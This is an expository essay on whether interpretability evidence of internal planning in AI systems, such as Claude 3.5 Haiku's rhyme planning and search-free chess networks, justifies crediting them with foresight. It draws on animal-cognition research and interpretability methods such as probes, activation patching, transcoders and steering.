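# Internal planning in AI systems and whether it justifies crediting them with foresight

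## The question, the argument and the tools for looking inside a network

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic, the first line of a couplet: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word had to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense. The model may have chosen "rabbit" before it began the line, or it may have produced one word after another and found the rhyme only at the end.

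These questions belong to the study of internal planning in artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI. Planning in the strict sense means forming possible courses of action, evaluating them by their predicted consequences and acting on the result. Researchers often use the word for something weaker, look-ahead, which means computing about later steps, such as future moves in a game, to choose the present one. They have reported planning or look-ahead in a network that plays chess, in a network that solves the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and in language models writing verse. Whether such findings justify crediting a system with foresight is a separate question. In its minimal sense, foresight is the capacity to represent a future state and act now in light of it. Stronger definitions add conditions that a system with minimal foresight could fail to meet.

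The couplet alone cannot show whether the model used foresight, because the explanations with and without foresight both predict the same two lines. In an overview of interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues list whether models "truly plan, or just convincingly fake it" among the questions that are hard to answer from behaviour.

### The same difficulty with animals

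Students of animal behaviour faced cases that fit more than one explanation long before anyone built a neural network. In the 1880s George Romanes, a protégé of Darwin's, compiled mostly anecdotal reports of clever animals. One described an orangutan that untied three knots in a rope that had been too short to reach a key. The witness added that the animal had recognised what stood between it and its desires. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, in *Building a science of animal minds*, recount the objection of the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan that the witness had observed the untying but only inferred the recognition, and that another witness to the same event might not have drawn that inference. The sentence "the model planned its rhyme" also combines an observation with an inference.

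Morgan turned this caution into a rule in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894). Under Morgan's canon, researchers should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty when a lower one would do. By this rule, they should not say that the model planned the couplet's rhyme if word-by-word production would give the same line. Morgan later exempted animals in which independent evidence already shows the higher process. Readers often mistake the canon for a ban on all mental explanations, and Curry's *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* sets out to correct this misreading.

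In *Are we in anthropodenial?*, the primatologist Frans de Waal (1997) named the opposite error anthropodenial, meaning blindness to the humanlike characteristics of other animals, or to the animal-like characteristics of ourselves. In practice, it means refusing in advance to see such traits. His example is Georgia, a chimpanzee who fills her mouth with water when she sees visitors coming, mingles with her group, waits for minutes if necessary, and sprays the visitors once they are close. A behaviourist would attribute this to past rewards, the shrieks and jumps of earlier victims, and would deny that Georgia was planning anything. De Waal points out that hardly anyone talks this way about people. With the couplet, the corresponding mistake would be to rule out planning before looking, on the ground that a language model only predicts the next word.

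Neither idea applies fully to machines. De Waal's positive argument rests on kinship: when two closely related species act alike, the mental processes behind their actions are probably alike too. A language model shares no ancestor with its users, so the argument does not support crediting it with similar processes. Morgan's ranking of faculties comes from an evolutionary scale, and there is no agreed scale on which searching for a rhyme late ranks below choosing one early. The two warnings still apply. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière, 2024) restates them for language models as biases towards unjustifiably seeing human qualities in them and unjustifiably judging them by human standards. One form of the second bias, which Millière calls mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a model's way of doing something as not really competent because people do it differently.

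Interpretability researchers may need Morgan's warning more than most. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2026) scored the abstracts of papers on language processing for sentences in which "he" or "she" would fit a system better than "it". Interpretability, ethics and dialogue were the three topics with the highest rates. This finding is about vocabulary, and a paper that uses words loosely can still report a sound experiment.

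Morgan also asked what opening up the animal would add. He imagined a chronometer with a mind, which studies other timepieces from the outside and explains them all by a mainspring like its own. When it takes them apart, it finds that some have works just like its own and infers that their psychology is similar. But the kitchen clock, with its weights and pendulum, has such different works that the chronometer declines to judge its psychology. A neural network is like the kitchen clock because its works are very different from ours. However, researchers can read and change any number inside the network, whereas Morgan had no comparable access to his animals.

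### The argument for foresight

The case for crediting an AI system with foresight on the strength of such evidence has five premises.

1. The system's behaviour fits explanations with foresight and explanations without it.
2. Evidence from inside the system may decide between them.
3. Inside, the system represents a future state and uses that representation to shape what it does now.
4. This foresight is the system's own, and not merely a product of how its developers trained it.
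5. The cases that researchers have found support a claim about the system in general.

The conclusion is that the system has foresight.

The argument starts from behaviour that fits both explanations, because if behaviour already excluded the rival explanation, nobody would need to look inside the network. Premise 2 is a claim about evidence, and a follower of Morgan could resist it by asking why a mechanism inside the network should count as the "higher" process at all. Experiments bear most directly on premise 3, which requires that the network hold information about what is coming and that this information affect what it produces. A network that held information about a coming rhyme, but whose choice of words was unaffected by it, would meet only the first requirement.

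Premise 4 is open to a different doubt, because training adjusts a network until its outputs score well, and this can produce a step that helps later even though nothing in the network represents the later benefit. The training history would then explain the step. Premise 5 needs more evidence than one couplet, which does not show how the same model writes a letter or a computer program. So the argument can fail at either of these last two premises even if every experiment behind premise 3 is sound.

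### Transformers and policy networks

A language model such as Claude is a transformer, a type of network that takes in a sequence of tokens and produces one new token at a time. Tokens are words, fragments of words and special characters; a line break counts as one. For each token, the network starts with a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. A layer typically has an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "starving" can draw on "carrot". The MLP processes information within a single position. Both add their results to the vector, and the next layer works from this running total, called the "residual stream".

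All the numbers that the network computes on the way, for one input, are its activations. They differ from one input to the next. The weights, which training has adjusted, stay the same. At the end of the stack, the vector at the last position yields a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities:

$p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$

The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the result. Each run of the network is called a forward pass. Generating the second line of the couplet took at least seven forward passes.

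In basic training, developers score a model on how well it predicts each next token, but the computation behind a token may also concern later ones. English puts "an" before "accountant" and "a" before "teacher", so a model chooses between "a" and "an" better if its activations already carry information about the coming noun. The accountant example comes from *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, a paper on this kind of planning. Attention also lets later positions draw on the activations at earlier ones, but not the reverse. Whatever the network computes at the line break after "grab it" therefore remains available while it produces every word of the second line. If the network plans the rhyme, the line break is one place where it could store the plan.

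A policy network instead takes a description of a situation and outputs a probability for each available action. In chess, the input is the position of the pieces and the output is a probability for each legal move. Many game-playing programs combine such a network with search, a procedure that tries candidate moves, follows them several turns deep and compares the results. These programs look ahead because their programmers wrote them to. The question about foresight concerns the policy network running alone, without search, when the move comes directly from its layers. A strong move might then result from computation about later moves, or only from a very good learned estimate of which moves tend to work in similar positions.

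### Reading activations and changing them

One example can illustrate all the main methods. Lindsey and colleagues introduce theirs with an unfinished sentence that calls for the capital of the state Dallas is in, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. Although this example doesn't involve planning ahead, it raises a similar problem, because the output is the same either way and can't show which process produced it.

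A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a network's activations. To look for Texas, they would collect the activation vectors $h$ at the names of many cities and fit a simple formula, say a score $w \cdot h + b$ for each state, so that the right state gets the highest score. If the probe also gets the state right for cities outside its training set, the activations contain information about which state a city is in. A probe cannot show whether the network uses that information. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui use probes to test whether the activations at the boundary between the lines of a couplet carry the rhyme that is still to come.

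Ma and Rui pair their probes with **activation patching**, which gives evidence about whether the model uses the information the probes find. Researchers replace some of the activations from one input with those from another and see whether the output changes. In this example, they would run the model on the Dallas prompt and again on a version with "Oakland", a city in California. They would then copy the activations at a chosen layer and position from the Oakland run into the Dallas run. If the answer switches from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the copied activations carry something the answer depends on. Researchers can repeat this at other layers and positions to find which activations affect the answer.

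With a probe, somebody has to decide beforehand what to look for. **Features** offer a way round this. A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activity that tends to respond to one recognisable concept. Individual neurons seldom do so, since most of them respond to several unrelated things, apparently because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore train a second network, a **transcoder**, to imitate the MLPs of the first with a much larger set of units, of which only a few are active at any moment. At layer $\ell$ the transcoder computes its feature activations from the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ as

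$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell} x^{\ell})$

where $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is a table of learned weights and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises the transcoder for departing from the output of the original MLPs, and also for having many features active at once. In the "cross-layer" version each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. To label one of them, researchers look at the passages of text on which it is active. A feature that responds to mentions of Texas gets the label "Texas", and its activity on the Dallas prompt suggests that the model represents Texas there, although the prompt never mentions it.

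An **attribution graph** maps how features act on one another for a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues put the transcoder in place of the original MLPs, add correction terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, and hold the attention patterns fixed at the values they had in the original run. With the calculation in this form, the direct influence of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is a product:

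$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$

Here $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The influences arriving at a feature add up to its total input, before the threshold applies. Researchers then prune away the minor connections and group features with similar meanings. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, one path runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combines with "capital" to lead to "say Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". A graph can show a candidate route from input to output, including steps that nobody thought to look for. The route remains a hypothesis about the original model, because the transcoder only approximates that model.

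To test the hypothesis, researchers return to the original network and use **steering**, which means strengthening, weakening or inserting a feature or direction while the network runs. The simplest form adds a multiple of the feature's direction $v$ to the activations, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where a positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Steering changes a concept the researcher has picked out, whereas patching brings in whatever activations another input produced. When Lindsey and colleagues suppress the Texas features and activate the California ones, the model answers "Sacramento". Steering can show that a feature influences the output, and whether it makes a given answer more or less likely.

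The same operation can test when the model selects the couplet's rhyme. If it selects "rabbit" before starting the second line, suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break should change how the line ends, and perhaps also the words that lead up to the ending. If it selects the rhyme only at the last position, suppressing those features that early should make no difference.

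## What foresight requires

If suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break changes how the couplet ends, then Claude 3.5 Haiku represented a word before producing it, and that representation shaped what it wrote. This would count as foresight by the minimal definition. Many psychologists would reserve the word for something closer to a person picturing next week's job interview. This section separates five conditions, starting with the least demanding.

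1. Fit: the behaviour suits a future state, but nothing in the system represents that state.
2. Prediction: the system represents a future state and acts on that representation.
3. Choice: the system represents several possible actions, evaluates their predicted consequences and acts on the result.
4. Provision: the system prepares for a need that it does not yet have.
5. Episodic foresight: the system imagines itself in a particular future event.

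Even minimal foresight requires prediction, not just behavior that fits what comes later. Choosing between options is planning in the strict sense. Someone can meet a demanding condition without meeting all the easier ones. For example, a person can vividly imagine a dental appointment and do nothing to prepare for it.

### Fit and prediction

An animal that hibernates may hoard food before its first winter. In *The evolution of foresight*, the psychologists Suddendorf and Corballis treat this as instinct. The animal has no memory of winter to base a prediction on. It hoards because its ancestors that stored food were more likely to survive, a kind of reason Dennett calls a free-floating rationale. Suddendorf and Corballis compare food stores with body fat, which nobody counts as evidence of foresight, and suspect that the two may not differ fundamentally as ways of preparing for a shortage.

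Prediction adds a representation of what is coming. Pavlov's dogs regularly heard a bell before their food arrived, and they began to salivate at the bell. *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) calls animals that can learn such connections Humean creatures, after David Hume, who thought that ideas that occur together come to prompt one another. This ability is very common, and even the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, can learn such connections.

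However, salivating at a bell does not prove that a dog represents food. Godfrey-Smith describes a very simple circuit that could produce this kind of learning. One neuron fires at the food, another fires at the bell, and both connect to a third that triggers salivation. At first, only the food neuron can make the third one fire. Because the bell and food keep arriving together, the connection from the bell neuron grows stronger, until the bell alone is enough. When the bell then rings without food, the food neuron stays silent, and nothing in the circuit represents food. Godfrey-Smith also quotes a theory from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson in which learning connects representations of events, so the bell would activate a representation of food. The dog salivates in both cases, but it meets the condition of prediction only if it has that representation.

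An animal that could only predict would also be oddly passive. It might learn that food follows whenever a certain lever goes down, but, as Godfrey-Smith points out, this knowledge would not lead it to press the lever. It could only wait for the lever to go down and then expect food.

### Dennett's four kinds of creature

In *Kinds of Minds*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett sorts creatures by how they arrive at good moves. He imagines a tower with four floors, each with one process that generates candidates and another that tests them. For Darwinian creatures, the candidates are whole organisms, generated by genetic mutation and recombination and tested by survival. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, also learn during their lives by trying out actions and repeating the ones that bring rewards. This works well unless an early mistake kills them.

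Popperian creatures avoid some of that risk by discarding bad actions before performing them. The philosopher Karl Popper said that this lets our hypotheses "die in our stead". Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also borrow tools for thinking from their culture. The most important of these tools are words, which help them come up with options and test them.

The Popperian creature is the first in this tower to have foresight, because it tests its options before acting. Natural selection and Skinnerian learning both work on consequences that have already happened. A rat presses a lever because earlier presses brought food, so we can explain its behavior without mentioning the next pellet. A Popperian creature responds to consequences that have not happened and, for the options it rejects, never will, so it must carry information about them. Dennett calls the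 place where this testing happens an "inner environment", but he does not mean a copy of the world. Pilots can safely make mistakes in a flight simulator that would be fatal in the air, and by his account they would also gain a Popperian advantage from a book about what can go wrong in the cockpit. The creature only has to operate as if it had asked itself what to think about before acting; it does not have to talk to itself.

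Dennett counts fish, amphibians and even many invertebrates as this kind of creature, on the ground that they use general information to sort their options before acting. One of his examples is a human infant who refuses to crawl onto a pane of glass above a drop, despite never having fallen. Godfrey-Smith objects that such a filter need not assess consequences at all, and that if any filtering by experience were enough, Pavlov's kind of conditioning would qualify. He would reserve the name for creatures that can work out what would happen if they did a certain thing. He thinks people can do this, but that it is not completely clear whether other animals can, with some mammals and birds as possible cases.

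Godfrey-Smith's standard is better for deciding whether something has foresight. The infant's fear may be inherited from ancestors for whom drops were dangerous, in which case it is only an example of fit. His standard also leaves open whether a given neural network qualifies. Every competent chess policy network would be Popperian by Dennett's looser standard, because it gives bad moves a low probability before anyone plays them. A network meets Godfrey-Smith's standard only if something inside it assesses the consequences of moves. The way it learned doesn't settle whether it does this. Training that strengthens whatever led to wins resembles Skinner's conditioning, but it could still produce a network that evaluates moves it has never made.

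In a reply to the philosopher Clatterbuck, Dennett (2019) described his four creatures as "just cartoons or caricatures" of real minds. He also agreed with her that Lloyd Morgan had seen the need for a new kind of mind at roughly the step from Skinnerian to Popperian creatures. A researcher who follows Morgan's canon should therefore not credit a network with evaluating options when habits formed by past rewards would explain the same moves.

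### Later needs and imagined episodes

*Insightful artificial intelligence* (Halina, 2021) describes a raven that found food hanging from its perch on a long string. After a few pecks at the string, it began pulling up a length, stepping on the slack and reaching down for more, and it completed thirty steps without an error. Some researchers think ravens run through the sequence in their heads first, though others explain the behaviour differently. If this raven did rehearse the steps, it chose among imagined options, but only to get food it already wanted.

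Provision requires acting for a need one does not yet have. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, nonhuman animals cannot do this because they cannot represent a need that differs from their present one. Suddendorf and Corballis propose testing whether an animal that has just drunk its fill will secure a drink for when it is thirsty again. One study suggests that children anticipate future needs from about the age of four. Adults can too, but their present state interferes, which is why hungry shoppers buy more treats. Suddendorf and Corballis found no convincing evidence against the hypothesis. In a commentary published with their article, Caroline Raby and colleagues replied that scrub-jays had already met this standard by storing food for the next morning's hunger. In *The human mind is a virtual time machine* (Bhattacharya, 2023), Suddendorf still argued that thinking about the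 future sets humans apart.

Episodic foresight involves imagining a particular future event with oneself in it. Suddendorf and Corballis treat it as half of what they call mental time travel, the ability to relive past events and "pre-live" future ones. They distinguish it from knowing facts about the future, such as that the sun will set this evening, which one can know without picturing the sunset. They link reliving and pre-living mainly because the two seem to fail together. Amnesic patients who cannot answer simple questions about yesterday also cannot say what might happen tomorrow. One amnesic patient, K.C., knew facts and how to play chess but could not recall any event in which he had learned them. His case suggests that a person can choose moves in a game without episodic foresight.

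Researchers disagree about whether episodic foresight has to be conscious. The psychologist Endel Tulving first defined episodic memory as memory of what happened, where and when. But people know where and when they were born without remembering it, and Tulving later made the experience of remembering essential to the definition. Suddendorf and Corballis adopt this idea and accept that such experience is private, so they look for voluntary behaviour that solves a problem the animal does not yet face. They count this behaviour as mental time travel only if it cannot be explained by chance, instinct, learned associations or general knowledge.

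Raby and colleagues reply that no animal experiment could meet that last demand. In their view, general knowledge of the future and episodic foresight may differ only in the sensation of experiencing the event beforehand, which no behaviour would reveal. They use one of Suddendorf and Corballis's own examples, the seating plan for a dinner, and point out that a host can work out who should sit where without picturing the evening.

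The seating plan is a good argument against requiring experience for foresight in general. It doesn't show that sensation is the only difference, because the amnesic patients have also lost the ability to say what might happen tomorrow.

Researchers also dispute whether foresight requires a self, for similar reasons. Suddendorf and Corballis suggest that people must identify with a future self whose wants differ from their present ones, and that this may depend on the understanding of other minds that children gain between the ages of three and four. In another commentary on Suddendorf and Corballis, Jiro Okuda points to patients with damage to both medial temporal lobes who could not imagine new experiences. They struggled to imagine a possible Christmas, but also something as impersonal as standing in the main hall of a museum, because they could not fit the fragments into a coherent scene.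 This suggests that they had lost a general ability to construct scenes, which people use to imagine their own future, among other things.

### AlphaGo's simulated games

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. Halina asks whether AlphaGo solves problems creatively by the standards psychologists apply to animals. She uses two criteria. The first is mental scenario building, which means simulating a sequence of actions, "consciously or not", before performing it. The second is domain-general understanding, or knowledge of properties that hold across different situations. In a classic experiment that illustrates the second criterion, people had to attach a lit candle to a wall using a book of matches and a box of thumbtacks. The solution is to tack the box to the wall as a shelf, which requires thinking of the box as a rigid object rather than as a container for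 tacks.

AlphaGo has a policy network that proposes moves and a value network that estimates how likely a position is to lead to a win. It combines them with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Before each real move, the program simulates many continuations of the game. At a position $s$ in such a simulation, it selects the move $a$ with the highest value of

$Q(s,a) + c \, P(s,a) / (1 + N(s,a))$

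Here $Q$ is the average result of earlier simulations that included the move, $P$ is the probability the policy network gave it, $N$ is the number of times the program has already tried it, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. That term shrinks as $N$ grows, so the program also explores moves it has tried less often. It scores each simulated line with the value network and a quick playout to the end of the game, then uses the score to update $Q$ for the moves along the line. After the simulations, it plays the move it tried most often.

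Halina concludes that this is scenario building. The program can consider a move without playing it, reject the move if the simulated games go badly, and find good moves that its training did not favor. It also passes Godfrey-Smith's stricter test for a Popperian creature, since the search assesses consequences. Without any search, the policy network still won 85% of its games against Pachi, an advanced amateur program, so strong play is poor evidence that a system has simulated anything.

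AlphaGo fails Halina's other criterion, domain-general understanding. Human players can adapt to Tibetan Go, which gives extra points for holding all four corners, but AlphaGo cannot, because its inputs and training fit only the standard game on a 19-by-19 board. This limits how widely AlphaGo can use its foresight, but it does not show that AlphaGo lacks foresight within the standard game. The criterion therefore bears more on premise 5 of the argument, about generality, than on premise 3.

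In *Do submarines swim?*, Carchidi (2022) objects to any description of AlphaGo in human terms. Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, he holds that human strategizing depends on rich and flexible innate structures. A person could, for example, make a rough board and play with stones found outdoors. AlphaGo's built-in structure, he argues, suits it only for Go. He compares arguing over whether AlphaGo strategizes to arguing over whether submarines swim, because such ordinary verbs have no precise scientific meaning.

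This is a fair warning about the word "mental" in "mental scenario building", but it has less force against the description of what the program does. AlphaGo generates moves, estimates where they lead and selects one on that basis, and a programmer can confirm this without deciding what "strategize" means. Carchidi and Halina agree that AlphaGo's abilities are specific to Go. Carchidi treats flexibility as part of strategizing, so for him this narrowness counts against any such description, whereas Halina assesses simulation and flexibility separately.

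### Four cases

An ordinary thermostat switches on the heating when a room falls below 20 degrees. This makes the room warmer later, but the device only compares the present temperature with its setting, and the setting is not a prediction. A more elaborate thermostat might calculate how long the house takes to warm up, and start the heating at 6:20 so that the room reaches 20 degrees by 7:00. It would represent a future state and act on it, which is all that minimal foresight requires. Anyone who finds this definition too weak should want a stronger one for neural networks too.

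A squirrel's first winter hoard looks like foresight, since the squirrel stores food months before it needs it. Grey squirrels even bite the seeds out of white oak acorns before storing them, which stops the acorns from germinating. But an inherited tendency is enough to explain a first hoard, so the hoard is evidence only that hoarding fits the squirrel's future needs. This doesn't settle how the same squirrel chooses a route through the trees.

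A **chess engine with programmed search** meets the conditions of prediction and choice, and its programmers can point to the code responsible. It does not meet the condition of provision, because even when it gives up a pawn for an attack ten moves later, its aim is still to win, and it is doubtful that the engine has needs at all. A policy network without search might give up the same pawn, but its programmers would have no search code to point to.

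A person may buy milk for tomorrow without wanting any tonight. They meet the first four conditions if they realise that the fridge will be empty, decide that going now is better than going before breakfast, and buy the milk because they will want it in the morning. They need not imagine the breakfast, just as Raby's host need not imagine the dinner. Someone who buys milk every Tuesday out of habit makes the same purchase, but may not be thinking about Wednesday at all.

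### What evidence from inside could establish

Prediction is the easiest condition to establish by examining a network's internals. A probe can find information about a later state, and patching or steering can show whether the present output depends on that information. Choice is much harder to establish, though it calls for the same kinds of experiment. Researchers would have to find at least two options and a predicted outcome for each, then show that changing a predicted outcome changes which option the network takes. Showing that a system has nothing beyond fit is also difficult, because a search that finds no representation of the future may have used the wrong probe.

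Such methods can only partly test for provision. An experiment could show that a system represents a future condition of its own that differs from its present one, and acts because of that representation, but the experiment could not by itself establish that the condition is a need. We know from biology that a jay needs food, but we have no comparable account of what a language model needs.

For episodic foresight, researchers might find a representation of a particular future event that includes the system itself, but this would leave open whether the system experiences anything. Suddendorf and Corballis hope that evidence from brains may eventually substitute for evidence of experience, though they admit that researchers do not agree on the conditions for awareness even in humans. Researchers can at least compare a person's brain activity with what the person reports, as Okuda and colleagues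 did when they scanned volunteers who were describing future and past events aloud. A language model can also describe an imagined future, but it learned to do so from human writing, so its descriptions are much weaker evidence that its activations accompany any experience.

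## When behaviour leaves the question open

According to premise 1, a system's behaviour fits an explanation with foresight and an explanation without it. If it fits both equally well, the result is a tie. Let $F$ be the explanation with foresight, $N$ the explanation without it and $B$ the observed behaviour. Then

$\frac{P(F \mid B)}{P(N \mid B)} = \frac{P(B \mid F)}{P(B \mid N)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(N)}$

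The left side is the odds of foresight after seeing the behaviour, and the last fraction is the odds before seeing it. In a tie, the middle fraction equals 1, so seeing the behaviour doesn't change the odds.

Two explanations can be tied on all the behaviour observed so far but predict different results for an experiment that nobody has run, in which case researchers have more work to do. The tie is much harder to break if the explanations predict the same result for every experiment that anyone could run without looking inside the system. Research on birds shows how difficult it can be to tell these situations apart.

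### Breakfast for a scrub-jay

According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, non-human animals cannot act for a need they do not yet have. An animal passes a behavioural test of this ability if it acts on a future need rather than its current one. The experimenter has to make the two needs differ and ensure that past rewards have not already trained the behaviour.

Raby and colleagues tried to do both in an experiment with eight western scrub-jays, published in 2007. On six consecutive days, each bird had access to one of two compartments. One had food first thing in the morning, and in the other the bird went without for two hours. Food was plentiful for the rest of the day but powdered, so the birds could not store it. On the sixth evening, the researchers unexpectedly provided whole items and opened both compartments. The jays had eaten their fill, yet they stored an average of about 16.3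 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, according to the review *Time in mind*. If the birds had no preference, a difference that large would turn up about one time in fifty. In a second experiment, each compartment served a different food, and the jays preferred to store in each compartment the food that had not been served there.

*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) discusses two explanations of such results that do not involve foresight. First, a jay that finds its stored food may remember storing it and become more likely to do the same again. This could explain experiments in which jays stored a food they were tired of eating, since those birds stored and retrieved food several times. It cannot explain Raby's results, because her birds stored food only once. Second, jays may tend to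 spread each food evenly by storing it wherever they have found less of it, which would protect them against a thief who raids one place. This would explain Raby's results.

Together, the two explanations account for all the published storing experiments that Amodio and colleagues considered. Foresight also accounts for them, with one process instead of two. Morgan's canon still favours the pair because it prefers lower processes to higher ones, regardless of how many are needed. Someone who cares more about using fewer processes could reasonably prefer foresight.

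Amodio and colleagues then designed an experiment to distinguish foresight from a tendency to spread food evenly. Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation for nine days and found food every other day. A bird that found food on day 1 would find it twice in the first compartment, once in the second and twice in the third. If it evens out its supplies, it should store most in the second. If it uses the pattern to plan ahead, it should expect to be in the first compartment without food on day 10, and store most there.

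The six birds that completed this experiment did neither. A statistical comparison of the possible explanations gave a probability of 0.72 to even storage across all three compartments, 0.16 to compensation for past shortages and 0.002 to planning for the future. An earlier version with two foods also supported neither hypothesis. Results from six birds of a different species, tested by a different method, do not overturn Raby's result, and the birds may have been unable to follow two cycles at once. But the design does show that an experiment could always have distinguished foresight from even spreading.

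In *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023) simulated birds without foresight. Each bird has levels of hunger, a memory of what it stored and where, and, for each site, a tendency to store food there that changes with experience. One rule strengthens this tendency whenever the bird is hungry near the site. A bird that goes hungry in one compartment at breakfast will therefore store more food there later, even though it has no expectations about the next day. Across 28 published experiments, a model with an explicit planning module did no better than this one.

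That is a tie in the formula's sense, though a loose one. Brea and colleagues adjusted each model separately for every experiment, and neither model could capture the large differences between experiments with a single set of values. The review *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that scrub-jays store food for mornings without breakfast but Canada jays do not, and that some planning results have failed to replicate. Much of the uncertainty about jays therefore comes from small and inconsistent experiments.

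### Ravens with stones and tokens

Jays store food by nature, so a critic can always suspect that a special instinct explains their behaviour. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, chose tasks for which ravens have no known instinct. They trained captive ravens to open an apparatus with a stone and to trade a token with a person for food. The first task took five trials to learn and the second took 35. Four birds learned each task.

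In the stone task, the ravens also learned that certain other objects did not open the apparatus. The next day they saw the apparatus with food inside but had no stone. An hour later, in a different place, they could pick one object from a tray that held the stone and three useless objects. The apparatus came back 15 minutes after that. The token task worked much the same way. Later experiments lengthened the delay to 17 hours, or added a piece of food to the tray that the raven could have at once but that was less attractive than what the stone or token would bring.

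| Delay before use | Immediate food on the tray | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | no | 89% | 99% |
| 17 hours | no | 94% | 100% |
| 15 minutes | yes | 74% | 73% |
| none | yes | 100% | 100% |

Kabadayi and Osvath make two main arguments that the birds were planning. All the birds chose the right object on their first trial, before the delayed task could have taught them anything. They also chose it more often when the reward came sooner, which suggests that they were considering when they would use it. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that the delay should have made no difference if the object had simply become attractive in itself.

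Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated the experiment with a learning rule that contains no plans. Suppose an animal in situation $S$ performs behaviour $B$ and finds itself in situation $S'$. It then updates two stored numbers:

$\Delta v_{S \to B} = \alpha_v (u_{S'} + w_{S'} - v_{S \to B})$

$\Delta w_S = \alpha_w (u_{S'} + w_{S'} - w_S)$

Here $v$ is the estimated value of the behaviour in that situation, and $u$ and $w$ are the inborn and learned values of what follows. The two $\alpha$ terms set the speed of learning. Food has inborn value, so using the stone successfully gives learned value to the apparatus. Because picking up the stone leads to the apparatus, the stone gains value too. The simulated raven usually chooses the option with the highest $v$, which after training is the stone.

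Lind ran the simulation on 500 artificial ravens. They preferred the right object from the start, did worse when the tray also held food and were nearly perfect when there was no delay. They did somewhat worse than the real birds with the stone. When Lind removed $w$, so that the artificial ravens could learn only from immediate rewards, they took the small piece of food and ignored the useful object. The real birds' behaviour therefore rules out the crudest kind of habit learning, but it doesn't settle whether they were planning or using a richer kind of learning that can pass value back along a chain of events.

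This weakens both of Kabadayi and Osvath's arguments. The first trial was the ravens' first chance to choose an object for later, but they had already earned food with that object five or 35 times. Lind points out that adding a delay also changed the schedule of rewards. With a delay, the ravens chose the object on one occasion and got food only when they used it on another, whereas without a delay every choice led directly to a reward. Osvath had accepted a similar point about apes in an earlier paper, *Great apes can defer exchange*, in which he and a colleague wrote that heavy training alone could explain which item the animals selected.

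However, Lind's simulation begins with an animal that already knows how to hold objects and find its way around. It does not explain why four of the five ravens kept the object safe and used it successfully in their first task, though they had never had to save one before. Perhaps ravens hide any valuable object, but the simulation does not show this.

In *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (2018), a reply to earlier critics who also favoured simpler explanations, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond what one can currently sense, in areas where one has no predisposition. Lind replies that his artificial ravens meet this definition even though they cannot simulate outcomes. Meeting it therefore does not show which of the two explanations is correct. The artificial raven stores a number that makes the stone attractive, but that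 number does not specify an apparatus, a place or a time.

A further experiment might separate the explanations. After training, researchers could show the ravens that the apparatus no longer works, with no stone in sight, and then offer the tray. A bird that chooses the stone because it expects to use it should lose interest immediately. In Lind's model, the stone would keep its value until the bird had taken it again and gained nothing. Lind recommends tests of this general kind, in which researchers change the value of an outcome and then observe the animal without further rewards. As with the jays, the explanations may be tied because of the limits of the experiments so far.

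### Chess without search

AlphaGo's policy network could already beat an amateur-level Go program without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a much stronger chess player that also works without search. They took positions from ten million human games and used Stockfish 16, a chess engine that does search, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained a transformer to predict these estimates, about 15 billion in all. To play, their program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

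The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The gap may have several causes. People often resign when they are losing, whereas programs play on and may punish small tactical mistakes more severely. Memorised positions cannot explain the result, since almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each of which required finding the full sequence of correct moves.

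Ruoss and colleagues attribute this success to good estimates of each position, because their player "cannot explicitly plan ahead". The program contains no search, but the network could calculate its estimates either by working through likely replies in its layers or by recognising patterns that usually lead to a win. They also raise the possibility that transformers learn to carry out the repeated steps of a search from layer to layer. In their tests, performance generally improved with more layers, up to about 16. This fits a hidden search, but more layers could also help a network recognise subtler patterns.

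An estimated chance of winning is already about the future, so a generous reader might say the network meets the minimal definition of foresight. The rating does not show whether the network also looks ahead to particular moves.

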